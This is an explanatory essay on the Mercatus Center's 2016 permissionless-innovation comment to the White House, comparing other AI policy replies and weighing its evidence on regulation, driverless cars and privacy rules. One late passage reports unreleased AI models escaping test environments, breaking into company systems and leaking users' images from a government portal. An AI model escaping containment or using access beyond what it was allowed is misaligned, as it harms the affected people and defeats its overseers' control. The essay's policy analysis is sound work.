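# The Mercatus Center's 2016 comment to the White House on the future of artificial intelligence

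## The 2016 White House request and the replies it drew

On 22 July 2016, Adam Thierer and Andrea Castillo, policy researchers at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, sent the White House a short comment on how the United States should govern artificial intelligence (AI). In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they recommended "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that government should deal with problems if and when they appear. They were answering a request for information (RFI), a notice in which a US agency asks for the public's views without proposing a rule, so they stated a general principle rather than objecting to a particular measure.

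### What the White House asked

The request came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. In May 2016, OSTP had announced a set of AI initiatives, including public workshops and a new subcommittee to coordinate federal agencies. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) followed on 27 June. Officials wanted "a view of AI across all sectors" so they could recommend directions for research and identify challenges and opportunities. The public had until 22 July to respond, and OSTP said it would not consider responses longer than 2,000 words.

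The notice listed eleven topics. The first four matched the four workshops that OSTP was co-hosting that year:

1. law and governance
2. ways to use AI for the public good
3. safety and control
4. effects on society and the economy
5. the most urgent basic questions in AI research
6. the main gaps in that research
7. scientific and technical training, including the strain on universities
8. steps to encourage research across disciplines
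9. data sets that could speed up development
10. "market shaping" tools such as incentive prizes
11. anything else OSTP should consider

Only the first topic clearly covered regulation, and most of the later ones concerned research and education. Respondents could choose which topics to answer but had to give the number of each. Some seem to have worked from a different list. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a reply from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington digital-rights group, lists nine topics and omits data sets and market shaping.

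OSTP said only that the workshops and the subcommittee's work "may feed into" a public report. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, published one in October 2016. By then, the four planned workshops had become five.

### The Mercatus Center and its comment

Mercatus is a free-market research centre that specialises in the effects of regulation. Private donors pay for its work, and foundations connected with the industrialist Charles Koch have been prominent among them. Thierer was the better known of the comment's two authors. His Mercatus staff profile, *Adam Thierer*, gives his years there as 2010 to 2022 and lists earlier posts at the Progress & Freedom Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation, all market-minded think tanks. Castillo, who later published as Andrea O'Sullivan, was a program manager.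 The comment's first page states that its ideas "do not represent official positions" of the centre or the university, so the argument belongs to Thierer and Castillo.

The comment applied an existing idea, permissionless innovation, to AI. Thierer had already published a book on it, and the comment's notes list nine other fields to which Mercatus researchers had applied it, from commercial drones and wearable devices to cryptocurrency. Thierer reposted the text on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that describes its purpose as keeping politicians' hands off the internet. He mentioned the word limit and said that a much longer report would follow.

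Thierer and Castillo argue that policymakers may want to restrict AI out of caution, but that the history of US technology policy shows they can address their worries without doing so. The model they recommend is the light-touch approach applied to the internet since the early 1990s. They describe real AI as more benign than Hollywood's killer robots and cite a forecast that its economic impact will be between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion over ten years. Some academics nonetheless want early legislation, a federal agency for AI or robotics, or a mandatory certification process for developers. Thierer and Castillo trace these proposals to the precautionary principle, which they define as the belief that society should hold innovations back until their developers prove them harmless. They grant that AI may cause some of the problems its critics describe, but they argue that regulators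 are rigid and slow, predict the future poorly, and block solutions when they block experiments. They add that AI is especially hard to regulate because its boundaries keep changing, so a rule meant for one application may hinder another. They conclude that government should look first for less restrictive remedies, exempt the many applications that pose little or no risk, and proceed cautiously even where the risks are substantial.

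Thierer and Castillo gave no topic numbers, although OSTP had asked for them. Nearly everything they wrote falls under topic 1. Their economic forecast and brief mention of fears about deindustrialisation touch on topic 4, and their examples of AI already in use, such as fraud detection and medical diagnosis, are close to topic 2.

They wrote very little on topic 3, safety and control. Besides the remark about Hollywood, they included only a footnote quoting the writer Jerry Kaplan on the havoc that AI systems might cause, which they list among the rationales for control and do not answer. They cited no technical research on safety, though some was available. In June 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a study of how machine-learning systems can go wrong in practice, and Google and several other respondents pointed OSTP to it. The word limit only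 partly explains the gap, since the comment runs to roughly 1,100 words before its footnotes.

### How common restraint was

Felten and Lyons (2016), two officials at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), reported 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and industry. That figure counts submissions and overstates the number of considered replies. OSTP's compilation, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), includes at least four respondents twice, with the same or nearly the same text. One entry reads, in full, "Use Clarke's three laws!", and IBM's entry is a link to an essay on its website.

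Mercatus's comment is number 159 of the 161 replies, listed under the name "Adam Theirer". The government's copy lacks the disclaimer and contains several of what look like scanning errors. For example, the sentence defining permissionless innovation has "a never invention" instead of "a new invention". Mercatus's own copy is therefore the better source for quotations.

Morgan Lewis' *Smart Regulations* (2016), a law firm's note on the October report, reports the government's view that commenters generally thought existing regulation sufficient, with adaptations only where necessary. The replies that discuss regulation mostly support this. Many do not discuss it, however, and people who answer a federal notice are not a representative sample of public or expert opinion. The replies suggest only that government restraint was the usual position, shared by Thierer and Castillo, among the organisations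 that chose to write about governance.

The Application Developers Alliance, a trade body with nearly 200 corporate members, used some of the same vocabulary as the Mercatus comment, asking for "light-touch" regulation and "permission-less" innovation. But its main reason was that AI products already had to obey the law. A health system that uses AI, it wrote, must comply with federal rules on patient privacy, and a self-driving car must comply with car safety rules. On this view, new rules would largely duplicate old ones, which is a more modest claim than the Mercatus one that advance regulation stifles discovery.

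### The same advice for different reasons

The reply most similar to the Mercatus comment came from Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a libertarian advocacy group. Hagemann (2016), in *A Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence*, answered only topic 4. He recommended that officials stop talking about doomsday scenarios and that regulators step in only when the prospect of harm becomes "realistic enough to merit government intervention". He cited the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can quantify, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Since nobody could quantify the danger of a runaway AI, he argued, officials should not speak as if it were a known risk. In the Niskanen Center's *2017 Policy Priorities*, he restated the position as "regulatory forbearance", which he considered the ideal starting point for any discussion of federal rules.

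Hagemann still wanted the state to provide unemployment insurance, retraining and other help for workers who lose their jobs to automation. Thierer and Castillo made no proposals on these matters. Castro and New (2016), writing for the Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, wanted a larger role for government than Hagemann did. They too rejected alarmist accounts of AI, but as part of a case for policymakers to actively support its development.

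James Cooper, who worked at the law school of the same university as Thierer and Castillo, filed a separate reply, number 147 in the compilation by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Citing costs and benefits, he argued that government should act on actual or likely harm, because such action has at least some chance of helping consumers and because a standard based on harm adapts to new technology more easily than a list of required practices. He added that markets correct many errors on their own. If a lender's software wrongly rejects good borrowers, a rival can profit by lending to them. He cited a subprime car dealer that raised both its profits and its lending by scoring customers more accurately.

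Cooper's examples are uneven. He cited a study in which women saw fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs than men did, and thought the likely cause was that other advertisers were outbidding the job service for women's attention. He may be right, but he offered no data, and the researchers had said that they could not assign responsibility. He also limited his argument in a way the Mercatus comment did not. Because courts and police departments have no competitors to correct their mistakes, he wanted policy to concentrate on government's own use of AI, for instance in criminal sentencing.

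Google asked for "a cautious and nuanced regulatory approach", arguing that machine learning was still young. It accepted that new rules might be necessary in areas such as safety, and wanted expert agencies to write them for specific uses in their own fields, alongside best practices and self-regulatory bodies. It also conceded that partial or biased data can produce discriminatory results, citing an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that courts were already using. Thierer and Castillo had put "fairness" in quotation marks and listed it among the critics' anxieties.

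Toyota was blunter and called regulatory frameworks "premature". It was partly worried about uneven treatment, since carmakers already face heavy regulation and software firms do not, so it wanted one approach across government. It also suggested that officials check whether agencies had enough expertise and legal authority to handle AI. Both companies and the developers' alliance had an obvious commercial interest in the answer.

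### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe, took the dangers of AI far more seriously than Mercatus did. MIRI told OSTP that AI would eventually surpass humans in general reasoning, that experts disagreed widely about when, and that researchers could already work on some of the resulting problems.

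MIRI's reply said researchers were concerned that a machine might pursue the goal its designers gave it too well, when that goal was not quite what they meant, rather than that it might become conscious and rebel, as in films. It quoted an argument by Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, about a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective constrains them. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them even though the system has done exactly what it was told.

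In its reply, MIRI proposed research on how to write objectives that capture what operators intend, how to make systems pursue those objectives reliably, and how to keep systems safe when the designers have made a mistake. The last area includes designing a system that its operators can shut down and that has no incentive to prevent or cause the shutdown.

MIRI nevertheless recommended "against broad regulatory interventions in this space", citing the uncertainty among experts and the good that AI could do in the near future. It therefore agreed with Thierer and Castillo on the advice while disagreeing about the danger. They took ignorance of the future as a reason to let experiments run and fix problems later, whereas MIRI took it as a reason to begin the safety work early. MIRI also wanted any policy to ensure, above all, that developers deploy the most powerful systems carefully and without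 haste, and it warned that a race between developers would tempt them to cut corners. These concerns fit poorly with a general presumption in favour of release.

The Hollywood passage in the Mercatus comment therefore answers a fear that these researchers did not hold. The US Chamber of Commerce did the same in a reply included in MIRI's selection, *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, attributing fears of rogue AI to the idea that machines can become sentient. Professional opinion in 2016 largely agreed with the sceptics on timing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. But it also called safety research urgent and asked government to consider whether some settings, such as high-speed financial trading, need limits on how fast and how widely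 machines make decisions.

### Replies that asked for more

The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote that government "must act quickly", noting that governments took nearly a century to respond to the industrial revolution with new systems of education and welfare. It proposed retraining, paid mid-career internships, a review of the safety net and better tools to detect bias in algorithms. None of these proposals would require developers to seek approval before releasing a product, so the group disagreed with Mercatus less than its call for speed suggests.

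Other replies came closer to contradicting the Mercatus comment. Frank Pasquale, a law professor whose book Thierer and Castillo cite as an example of the critics' worries, told OSTP that slowing down automation that "controls, stigmatizes, and cheats innocent people" is a vital job for regulators. Human Rights Watch asked for a precautionary international ban on fully autonomous weapons, which no one had yet built. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted funders to reserve at least 5 per cent of AI research money for safety and related work. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a young research non-profit, favoured public funding for work on aligning AI with its users' values, so that researchers could address the problem before it caused serious harm.

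In a reply compiled by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Erin Hahn and two colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory raised a problem for those who prefer to address harms after they occur. They noted that a manufacturer avoids liability for negligence by warning consumers of foreseeable risks. AI systems may behave in ways their makers did not foresee, and they wrote that the traditional framework fails in such cases. Strict liability, which requires no finding of fault, might replace it, though they thought it would leave questions of compensation unresolved. Lawsuits are among the main ex post (after-the-fact) remedies, so if Hahn and her colleagues were right, a government that chose to wait for harm might first have to change liability law.

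## The default rule: innovation allowed unless serious harm is shown

Thierer and Castillo stated their rule in two sentences and left its main terms undefined. A year later, they and Raymond Russell expanded the comment into a long paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017), which filled some of the gaps. The paper kept much of the comment's wording and added a burden of proof, a list of remedies and a footnote on exceptions.

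### How the rule works

Under permissionless innovation, a developer needs no licence and does not have to show that a product is safe. Anyone who wants to stop the product must make the case against it. The 2016 comment only implies this last point, but Thierer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that opponents of technological change "should bear the burden of proving the harms they allege".

Under the precautionary principle, as Thierer and Castillo define it, the developer carries the burden of proof instead. Both rules would allow a product that everyone knows to be safe, so the choice between them matters little when the evidence is good. When the evidence is thin, permissionless innovation allows products that the precautionary principle would block. Evidence about a new technology is nearly always thin at first, so the choice of default decides many cases by itself.

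The comment gives no standard of proof for a "compelling case" and does not specify who would judge one. In the 2017 paper, the main text suggests that AI technologies may warrant more regulatory attention if they create "substantial risks to public welfare". A footnote to the same sentence says this may be so when the threatened harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". That is a much higher threshold, since many substantial risks would not meet all five conditions.

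If harm occurs, government deals with it afterwards. Thierer and colleagues list existing law and the common law (which includes lawsuits for injury), insurance, competition, industry self-regulation and public education, followed by "targeted, limited legal measures for truly hard problems". They also favour soft law, such as voluntary codes of conduct.

Their list is in some tension with another of their recommendations, to keep and expand the legal immunity of intermediaries when third parties misuse a service. They also warn that overly strict liability can discourage innovation. But when nobody reviews a product in advance, the risk of a lawsuit is one of the main reasons for a developer to take care. A government that followed all of this advice could leave some victims with little recourse.

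### Three arguments against ex ante regulation

Thierer and Castillo begin their case against ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before a product is released or a harm occurs, with the difficulty of predicting what will be dangerous. They rely on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that regulators must write rules for general cases and so will forbid some beneficial actions, including some that would have made people safer. Regulators also act before the evidence is in, the argument goes, so they often guess wrong about what is dangerous and compensate with blanket prohibitions. On this view, people mostly learn what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes.

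Thierer and Watney (2016), in *Comment on the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, added a point from antitrust scholarship, that people can see and correct the damage when government allows a bad product, but nobody learns what they have missed when it blocks a good one. This seems right for mistakes that society can correct. A typical antitrust mistake is to leave a firm with too much market power, which new competitors may wear down. The argument is weaker when the mistake kills someone. Developers, like regulators, may also be wrong about which products are safe.

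Thierer and Watney next argue that agencies are rigid and slow. Their best evidence comes from aviation, where federal certification typically takes three to five years and took eight for the Boeing 787. They also found that the cost of producing civilian aircraft rose 167 per cent between 1985 and 2016, compared with 43 per cent for cars, and attributed part of the gap to regulation. This cost comparison is much less convincing, because they considered only a few other explanations, such as the price of aluminium, and the two industries differ in many ways.

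Scherer (2016), whose *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* the comment criticises, accepted much of the complaint. He wrote that a federal rule might not take effect until a product has done harm or become obsolete, and that the few people who understand a new technology can usually earn more in industry than at an agency. But he thought courts were slow too, because they cannot begin to set a standard until someone suffers harm and sues, and years may pass before a state's highest court settles the matter. Slow agencies are therefore a reason to prefer ex post remedies only if those remedies work faster, and Thierer and Castillo did not compare the two.

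The complaint has lasted. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, agree that legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. They do not conclude that government should wait. They worry that relying on industry for standards hands decisions about values to people whom voters cannot hold to account, and they propose a market in regulatory services under public oversight. (Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.)

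Finally, Thierer and Castillo argue that "AI" covers too many things for one set of rules. Ryan Calo, a University of Washington law professor whose position they oppose, describes a good example in Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that it would have imposed heavy obligations on ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems. The state had to repeal and replace the definition.

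This is a strong argument against a single rule for every use of AI, but a weaker one against rules for particular uses or an agency that sorts systems by risk. It is also weaker than it was in 2016, because many products can now use the same general-purpose model, and a flaw in that model may appear in all of them. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) observe in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that policymakers increasingly want to regulate AI technology itself as well as its particular applications, and examine the broader risks that law might address.

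### The proposals that the comment opposed

Thierer and Castillo named three proposals for new laws or agencies and gave a single description of all three. They wrote that these would create a certification process "requiring innovators to subject their technologies to regulatory review" or would at least advise other officials. That description, including the charge that the proposals reflect precautionary reasoning, fits one of the three reasonably well.

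Scherer proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. Applicants would hand over their complete source code and test results, and the agency would run tests of its own. But certification would be optional. Scherer expressly declined to give the agency the power to ban products, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has over medicines. He relied on liability instead:

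| | Certified system | Uncertified system |
|---|---|---|
| May a company sell it? | Yes | Yes |
| What must a victim prove? | Negligence in design, manufacture or operation | That the system caused the harm; no proof of fault |
| Who pays? | The negligent party, with a public fund if the companies are insolvent | Any company in the chain of development, sale or operation, for the full amount |

To support its description, the comment quotes Scherer's phrase about ensuring "the safety and security" of AI. In his article, the phrase refers to developers who "choose to forego certification". He wanted the threat of strict liability to make them careful anyway. Thierer and Castillo misused the phrase to suggest that certification was compulsory, and the 2017 paper repeats the error.

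A better objection would have been that strict liability for the full amount might frighten small firms so much that certification became compulsory in practice. Scherer himself noted that some companies may leave an industry when courts impose strict liability on it.

Calo's Federal Robotics Commission would have been mainly an advisory body. He was struck that federal car-safety officials had to ask NASA for help because they couldn't tell whether software was making Toyotas accelerate. He wanted a small staff of engineers and lawyers to fund research, advise other agencies and legislators, and file court briefs. He called creating a full enforcement agency at that stage "deeply inadvisable," and he rejected a default rule against the use of robots, naming the precautionary principle. The comment's remark about advice applies to his proposal, but its claim about precautionary reasoning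 is wrong in his case.

Calo's proposal still gave some reason for suspicion. He wanted "the kernel of an agency" in place that could eventually regulate robotics in earnest, and one of his own precedents, the Federal Radio Commission, grew into the Federal Communications Commission. *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, a reply in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, acknowledged that Calo did not want an enforcement agency but doubted that his good intentions would hold, given the record of other bureaucracies.

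In *An FDA for Algorithms*, the published version of the working paper that the comment cites, Andrew Tutt (2017) proposed that companies should need a federal agency's permission before selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms. They would have to show that the product was safe and effective for its intended use. Tutt argued that criminal law and lawsuits would be inadequate because it is hard to define negligence for a system that learns, to trace an error to its cause, and to divide responsibility among the people who wrote the code, supplied the data and used the result.

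Even so, Tutt thought most algorithms were "no cause for concern" and expected the vast majority to escape federal scrutiny. He described a scale from fully predictable programs to systems that improve themselves, and suggested regulating only the most opaque and dangerous types. He also proposed lighter powers, including voluntary standards and disclosure. The comment omits these limits, which address much of Mercatus's concern about treating all AI alike.

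Pre-market approval has other problems. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification" and of industry capturing the regulator. Thierer and Neil Chilson also stressed the risk of capture in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), arguing that established companies would help write the rules and use them to raise their rivals' costs.

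Thierer and colleagues did make one improvement in 2017, when they attributed precautionary reasoning only to proposals that give regulators "broad prohibitory authorities". That limit would exclude both Scherer's and Calo's proposals.

### Driverless cars and the cost of delay

The 2017 paper's main example of harmful caution is the driverless car. Its figures come from Thierer and Watney, who were responding to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) suggestion that it might need the power to approve automated vehicles before sale.

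| Slowdown in adoption | Projected extra road deaths | Length of rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 15,500 | 31 years |
| 10 per cent | 34,600 | 33 years |
| 25 per cent | 112,400 | 40 years |

Thierer and Watney drew an S-shaped curve for the share of miles that automated vehicles would drive, flattened it by each percentage, and counted the additional deaths as people went on driving themselves. They made these assumptions:

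- Adoption begins in 2017, takes 30 years without regulatory delay, and levels off at 95 per cent.
- Total miles driven grow by 2 per cent a year.
- Human drivers continue to cause 1.106 deaths per 100 million miles.
- Automated vehicles are twice as safe as human drivers at first and ten times as safe after 30 years.
- Each automated vehicle covers 1.5 times as many miles as a human driver.

Thierer and Watney assumed several values for the slowdowns because, they said, it was impossible to predict how much approval would delay adoption. More importantly, they assumed that approval would not make vehicles any safer, so a review cannot prevent any deaths in their model. The figures show how much harm delay would cause if driverless cars were already safer than human drivers, which is what a review would be meant to check.

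The evidence on that point was slight. Tesla cars had driven 222 million miles on Autopilot, which a human driver supervises, with one US death. Thierer and Watney admitted that the sample was small. One death over that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate they used.

The rollout has also been much slower than they assumed. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association reported that its members' vehicles had driven over 145 million autonomous miles on US public roads by May 2025, less than 1/20,000 of the miles Americans drive in a year. Federal pre-market approval cannot explain the slow rollout, because Congress never authorised it. Watney later said that he had expected a lot more pushback than he was seeing, as quoted in R Street Institute's *Regulators are eager for driverless cars*.

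Thierer and Watney nonetheless had a point about approval, as Tutt's own proposal helps to show. Tutt suggested, as a sample standard, that a self-driving car should have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. If fatal accidents occur at random at a steady rate, a developer would need to drive about 265 million miles without one to prove this. The association's members had not driven that far combined by May 2025. Developers could gather this evidence only by deploying their cars, so they could not provide it to a regulator who required it before deployment. Tutt's idea of conditional approval, such as for motorways only, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

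Congress is now considering something in between. According to Reason's *Driverless Cars* (2026), the SELF DRIVE Act would have manufacturers certify their own vehicles using a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers would have to make this argument but would not have to wait for the government to accept it. The bill would also raise a cap on deployment from 2,500 vehicles to 90,000.

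### When a harm cannot be repaired

The best default depends heavily on how much of the damage people can undo, as an example with illustrative numbers shows.

Suppose a new product has a 95 per cent chance of being safe and a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. A safe product brings benefits worth 10 in its first year. A dangerous one does damage worth 400 before anyone withdraws it. Government can allow the product at once, or delay it for a year of review and forfeit the first year's benefits. Immediate release has an expected benefit of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and expected damage of 0.05 × 400 = 20, minus whatever later remedies can repair.

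| | Remedies repair 90 per cent of the damage | Remedies repair nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 9.5 − 2 = **+7.5** | 9.5 − 20 = **−10.5** |
| Review that catches every dangerous product | **0** | **0** |
| Review that catches 40 per cent of them | **−1.2** | **−12** |

With the same product and the same odds, releasing at once is better than a reliable review if remedies can repair more than about half the damage (52.5 per cent). The bottom row puts numbers on Wildavsky's argument that if reviewers are bad enough at spotting danger, releasing at once is better even when the harm is permanent. So the case for permissionless innovation needs either good remedies or bad regulators, and the quality of both will vary from one use of AI to another.

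Thierer's most persuasive reply is that delay can also do permanent harm, since people can die while a life-saving product is under review. Irreversibility therefore does not always favour caution. A government has to estimate the deaths from both allowing a product and delaying it, and the driverless-car model included only one of these.

### Which AI risks would pass the five-part test

The footnote with the five conditions cites Technology Liberation Front's *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016), which Thierer wrote before a public discussion with Wallach, a bioethicist, about how far society should control innovations in advance. If a risk must meet all five conditions, few AI risks would qualify.

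The harm from biased hiring software can be probable, tangible and immediate, but it is not catastrophic in the ordinary sense, and courts can usually compensate the victims. A defect in a driverless car can kill someone, which is irreversible, but it would rarely be a catastrophe for society. Losing human control of a very powerful AI system would be irreversible and catastrophic. Experts disagree about how probable this is, and few would have called it immediate in 2017.

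Events in 2026 have made some of these dangers more tangible. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes unreleased models that escaped from their test environments inside AI companies and attempted cyberattacks. In one case, 700 OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that provides AI infrastructure. OpenAI's agents also entered a non-public Australian government health portal and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. These harms were real and immediate, and the image leak can't be fully undone, but they would fail the test because they were not catastrophic. They also occurred before the companies released the models, so even Tutt's approval before sale would not have covered them.

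The requirement that a harm be "highly probable" is hard to defend. In the example above, the product has only a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, yet releasing it is clearly the wrong choice if the damage is permanent and the review is good. A sensible test would weigh probability against severity, so that a very large loss could justify action even if it were fairly unlikely. The requirement that a harm be immediate also conflicts with Thierer and Castillo's view that regulators are slow. If they are right, a government that waits until a catastrophe is highly probable and immediate will probably act too late.

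Thierer has since narrowed the test's scope. In a later post on the Technology Liberation Front, he distinguished "hard" from "soft" forms of the precautionary principle and denied that he rejected every preemptive rule. He said he was mostly concerned with outright prohibitions because they end all further experiment. He also presented the five conditions as grounds for a ban, with "potentially catastrophic" in place of "catastrophic". The test is more reasonable when limited to bans, but it then doesn't cover milder measures such as testing, disclosure or Scherer's optional certification, which were most of what the comment had opposed.

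The distinction also shows a weakness in the comment's definition of precaution, which requires developers to prove that they will cause no harm at all, even to traditions and cultural norms. Weaker versions are common. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Even Tutt asked only that driverless cars be about as safe as human drivers were in 2012.

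Another objection is that new technology can put people at risk without their consent. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, complained that companies testing driverless cars on public roads were making commuters "the guinea pigs". Thierer and Watney replied that the public is already part of an experiment with human drivers, with terrible results. That is a fair answer if the new cars are safer, but it does not help a pedestrian who is put at risk while companies find out and, unlike a buyer, cannot decline the product. Thierer and Watney trusted courts and class actions to protect such people. Scherer was less confident, since lawyers choose cases for the likely payout rather than for the harm they might prevent, and a company may be insolvent by the time it loses.

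By 2023 Thierer's practical advice had become more moderate than the five-part test. He and Chilson still opposed licensing and a new AI agency, and they added that companies now update AI systems weekly or even daily, so a formal audit could be obsolete before it was finished. But in their R Street Institute article they asked regulators to prioritize high risks that neither social norms nor existing agencies handle effectively, and to look first at strengthening agencies that already know the industry. A risk can meet that description without being highly probable, immediate or irreversible.

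## The supporting evidence: the internet, an economic forecast and a view of AI

Thierer and Castillo supported their default rule with three factual claims. They cited American internet policy as proof that the approach works, used a forecast to show how much AI could be worth, and described dangerous AI as fiction. Most of the detail is in the 2017 paper.

### American internet policy in the 1990s

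Thierer and colleagues credit the US government with three decisions. In 1994 the Clinton administration opened the internet to commerce. Until then, only government agencies and university researchers had been using it. Congress then passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which did not extend the old rules for broadcasters and telephone companies to the internet. Section 230 of that law protects websites from liability for what their users post. In 1997 the administration said in its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid "undue restrictions on electronic commerce".

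These policies plausibly helped. Section 230 is the clearest case, since a site with millions of posts could hardly check each one for libel. But the law fits the Mercatus rule awkwardly, because it removed many of the lawsuits that the rule relies on. The 1990s are therefore a precedent for sparing an industry some remedies after harm occurs, as well as regulation beforehand.

### The comparison with Europe

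The European Union adopted a Data Protection Directive in 1995, which restricted how companies could collect and use personal data. Thierer and colleagues argue that the directive largely kept European firms from building businesses on targeted advertising, as Google and Facebook did, and that the European firms then struggled to raise venture capital (money for young, risky companies in return for part ownership). As evidence, they cite a 2015 list of the world's 20 leading internet companies, of which 11 were American and none came from the EU.

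The other nine were from China, Japan and South Korea. China censored the internet heavily and kept out many foreign competitors, so a country could evidently produce internet giants without a policy like America's. Thierer and colleagues also acknowledge a growing consensus that much of the gap between the United States and Europe is "fundamentally cultural", with Americans more willing to take risks and forgive failure. If so, Europe's cautious laws may partly result from the same attitudes, and changing the laws would achieve less than the comparison suggests.

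Their sources on the directive do not fully support their conclusion. On advertising, they cite Goldfarb and Tucker (2012), who wrote in *Privacy and Innovation* that privacy rules may affect how much data-based innovation occurs and in what direction, but that the impact can be "extremely heterogeneous". On venture capital, they cite a paper by the economist Josh Lerner for Analysis Group, an economic consultancy. That paper seems to concern a different law. In *Where Policy, Economics Intersect*, Analysis Group describes its work with Lerner on privacy and online advertising as a study of the EU's 2002 Privacy and Electronic Communications Directive.

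The same consultancy describes better evidence for the general idea. After a US court ruled for the cable company Cablevision in a copyright case over its remote video storage, venture investment in American cloud-computing firms rose relative to Europe. The researchers estimated the extra investment at $728 million to about $1.3 billion over two and a half years. This suggests that removing a specific legal doubt can attract money to a new industry.

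### Privacy rules and investment since 2018

Researchers got a better opportunity to measure the cost of privacy rules in May 2018, when the EU began to enforce its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes the GDPR as an extension and refinement of the 1995 directive. The GDPR's effects are a reasonable, if indirect, test of what Thierer and colleagues claimed.

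Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared how venture deals changed in the EU and in the United States between July 2017 and September 2018. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that influenced both places equally. They found 17.6 per cent fewer weekly deals in the EU and 39.6 per cent less money raised in the average deal. The effects were especially widespread among companies up to three years old.

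They had only about four months of data from after enforcement began, and their method would also capture any other change that affected only one side, such as the US corporate tax cut of January 2018. The published version partly answers these objections. According to INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal, the researchers used almost a year of later data, also compared the EU with the rest of the world, and still found a major reduction in deals.

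*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) then used data from 2014 to 2019 to examine which investors had pulled back. Deals led by US investors fell by 20.63 per cent relative to the American market. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98 per cent, but that result was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. US investors joined more deals that Europeans led, which offset part of the loss.

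In another version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries more exposed to data rules with those less exposed. This is a stronger design, because a general European slowdown would affect both groups. Financing rounds with US investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 per cent in the more exposed industries, relative to the others.

Strict privacy rules therefore probably do reduce investment in young companies that depend on data, and the best evidence concerns American investors. But the gap that Thierer and colleagues wanted to explain is much larger. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) puts venture investment in 2016 at about €6.5 billion in the EU and €39.4 billion in the United States. If the 1995 directive had reduced EU venture investment by a fifth, the total without it would have been about €8.1 billion. Even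 if the directive had halved investment, the total without it would have been €13 billion, about a third of the American figure.

Some advocates make the effect look bigger. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), a commentary from a think tank that the Mercatus comment also quotes, sets the 26 per cent beside a cumulative transatlantic gap of $1.21 trillion between 2015 and 2024. The $1.21 trillion is not the cost of the GDPR, which firms did not have to follow for the first three of those years.

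### Other explanations for the gap

Jia and colleagues describe a long-standing shortage of large investors in Europe. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds of more than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU. Thierer and colleagues are inconsistent about this, crediting Europe with "ample investment capital" but then saying that its firms could not raise enough. Capital may not be decisive, however. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that capital is not what most innovation ecosystems lack, and notes that only 46 per cent of acquired AI companies had received venture capital.

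Market size is another possible explanation. An American start-up could sell to a large population with one main language and one currency, while a European one soon had to expand across borders. Public research also mattered, because the US government paid for the networks that became the internet. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a publicly funded laboratory in Geneva. None of the studies above separates these influences from 1990s policies, and the American policy may have worked only in combination with them.

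### How far AI resembles the early internet

Thierer and colleagues think the lesson applies to AI because AI uses the same building blocks as the digital economy, such as code, computers and large databases. The comparison is good in some respects. The internet and AI both have many uses, small firms can build products on them cheaply, and nobody in 1995 or 2016 could have listed those products in advance.

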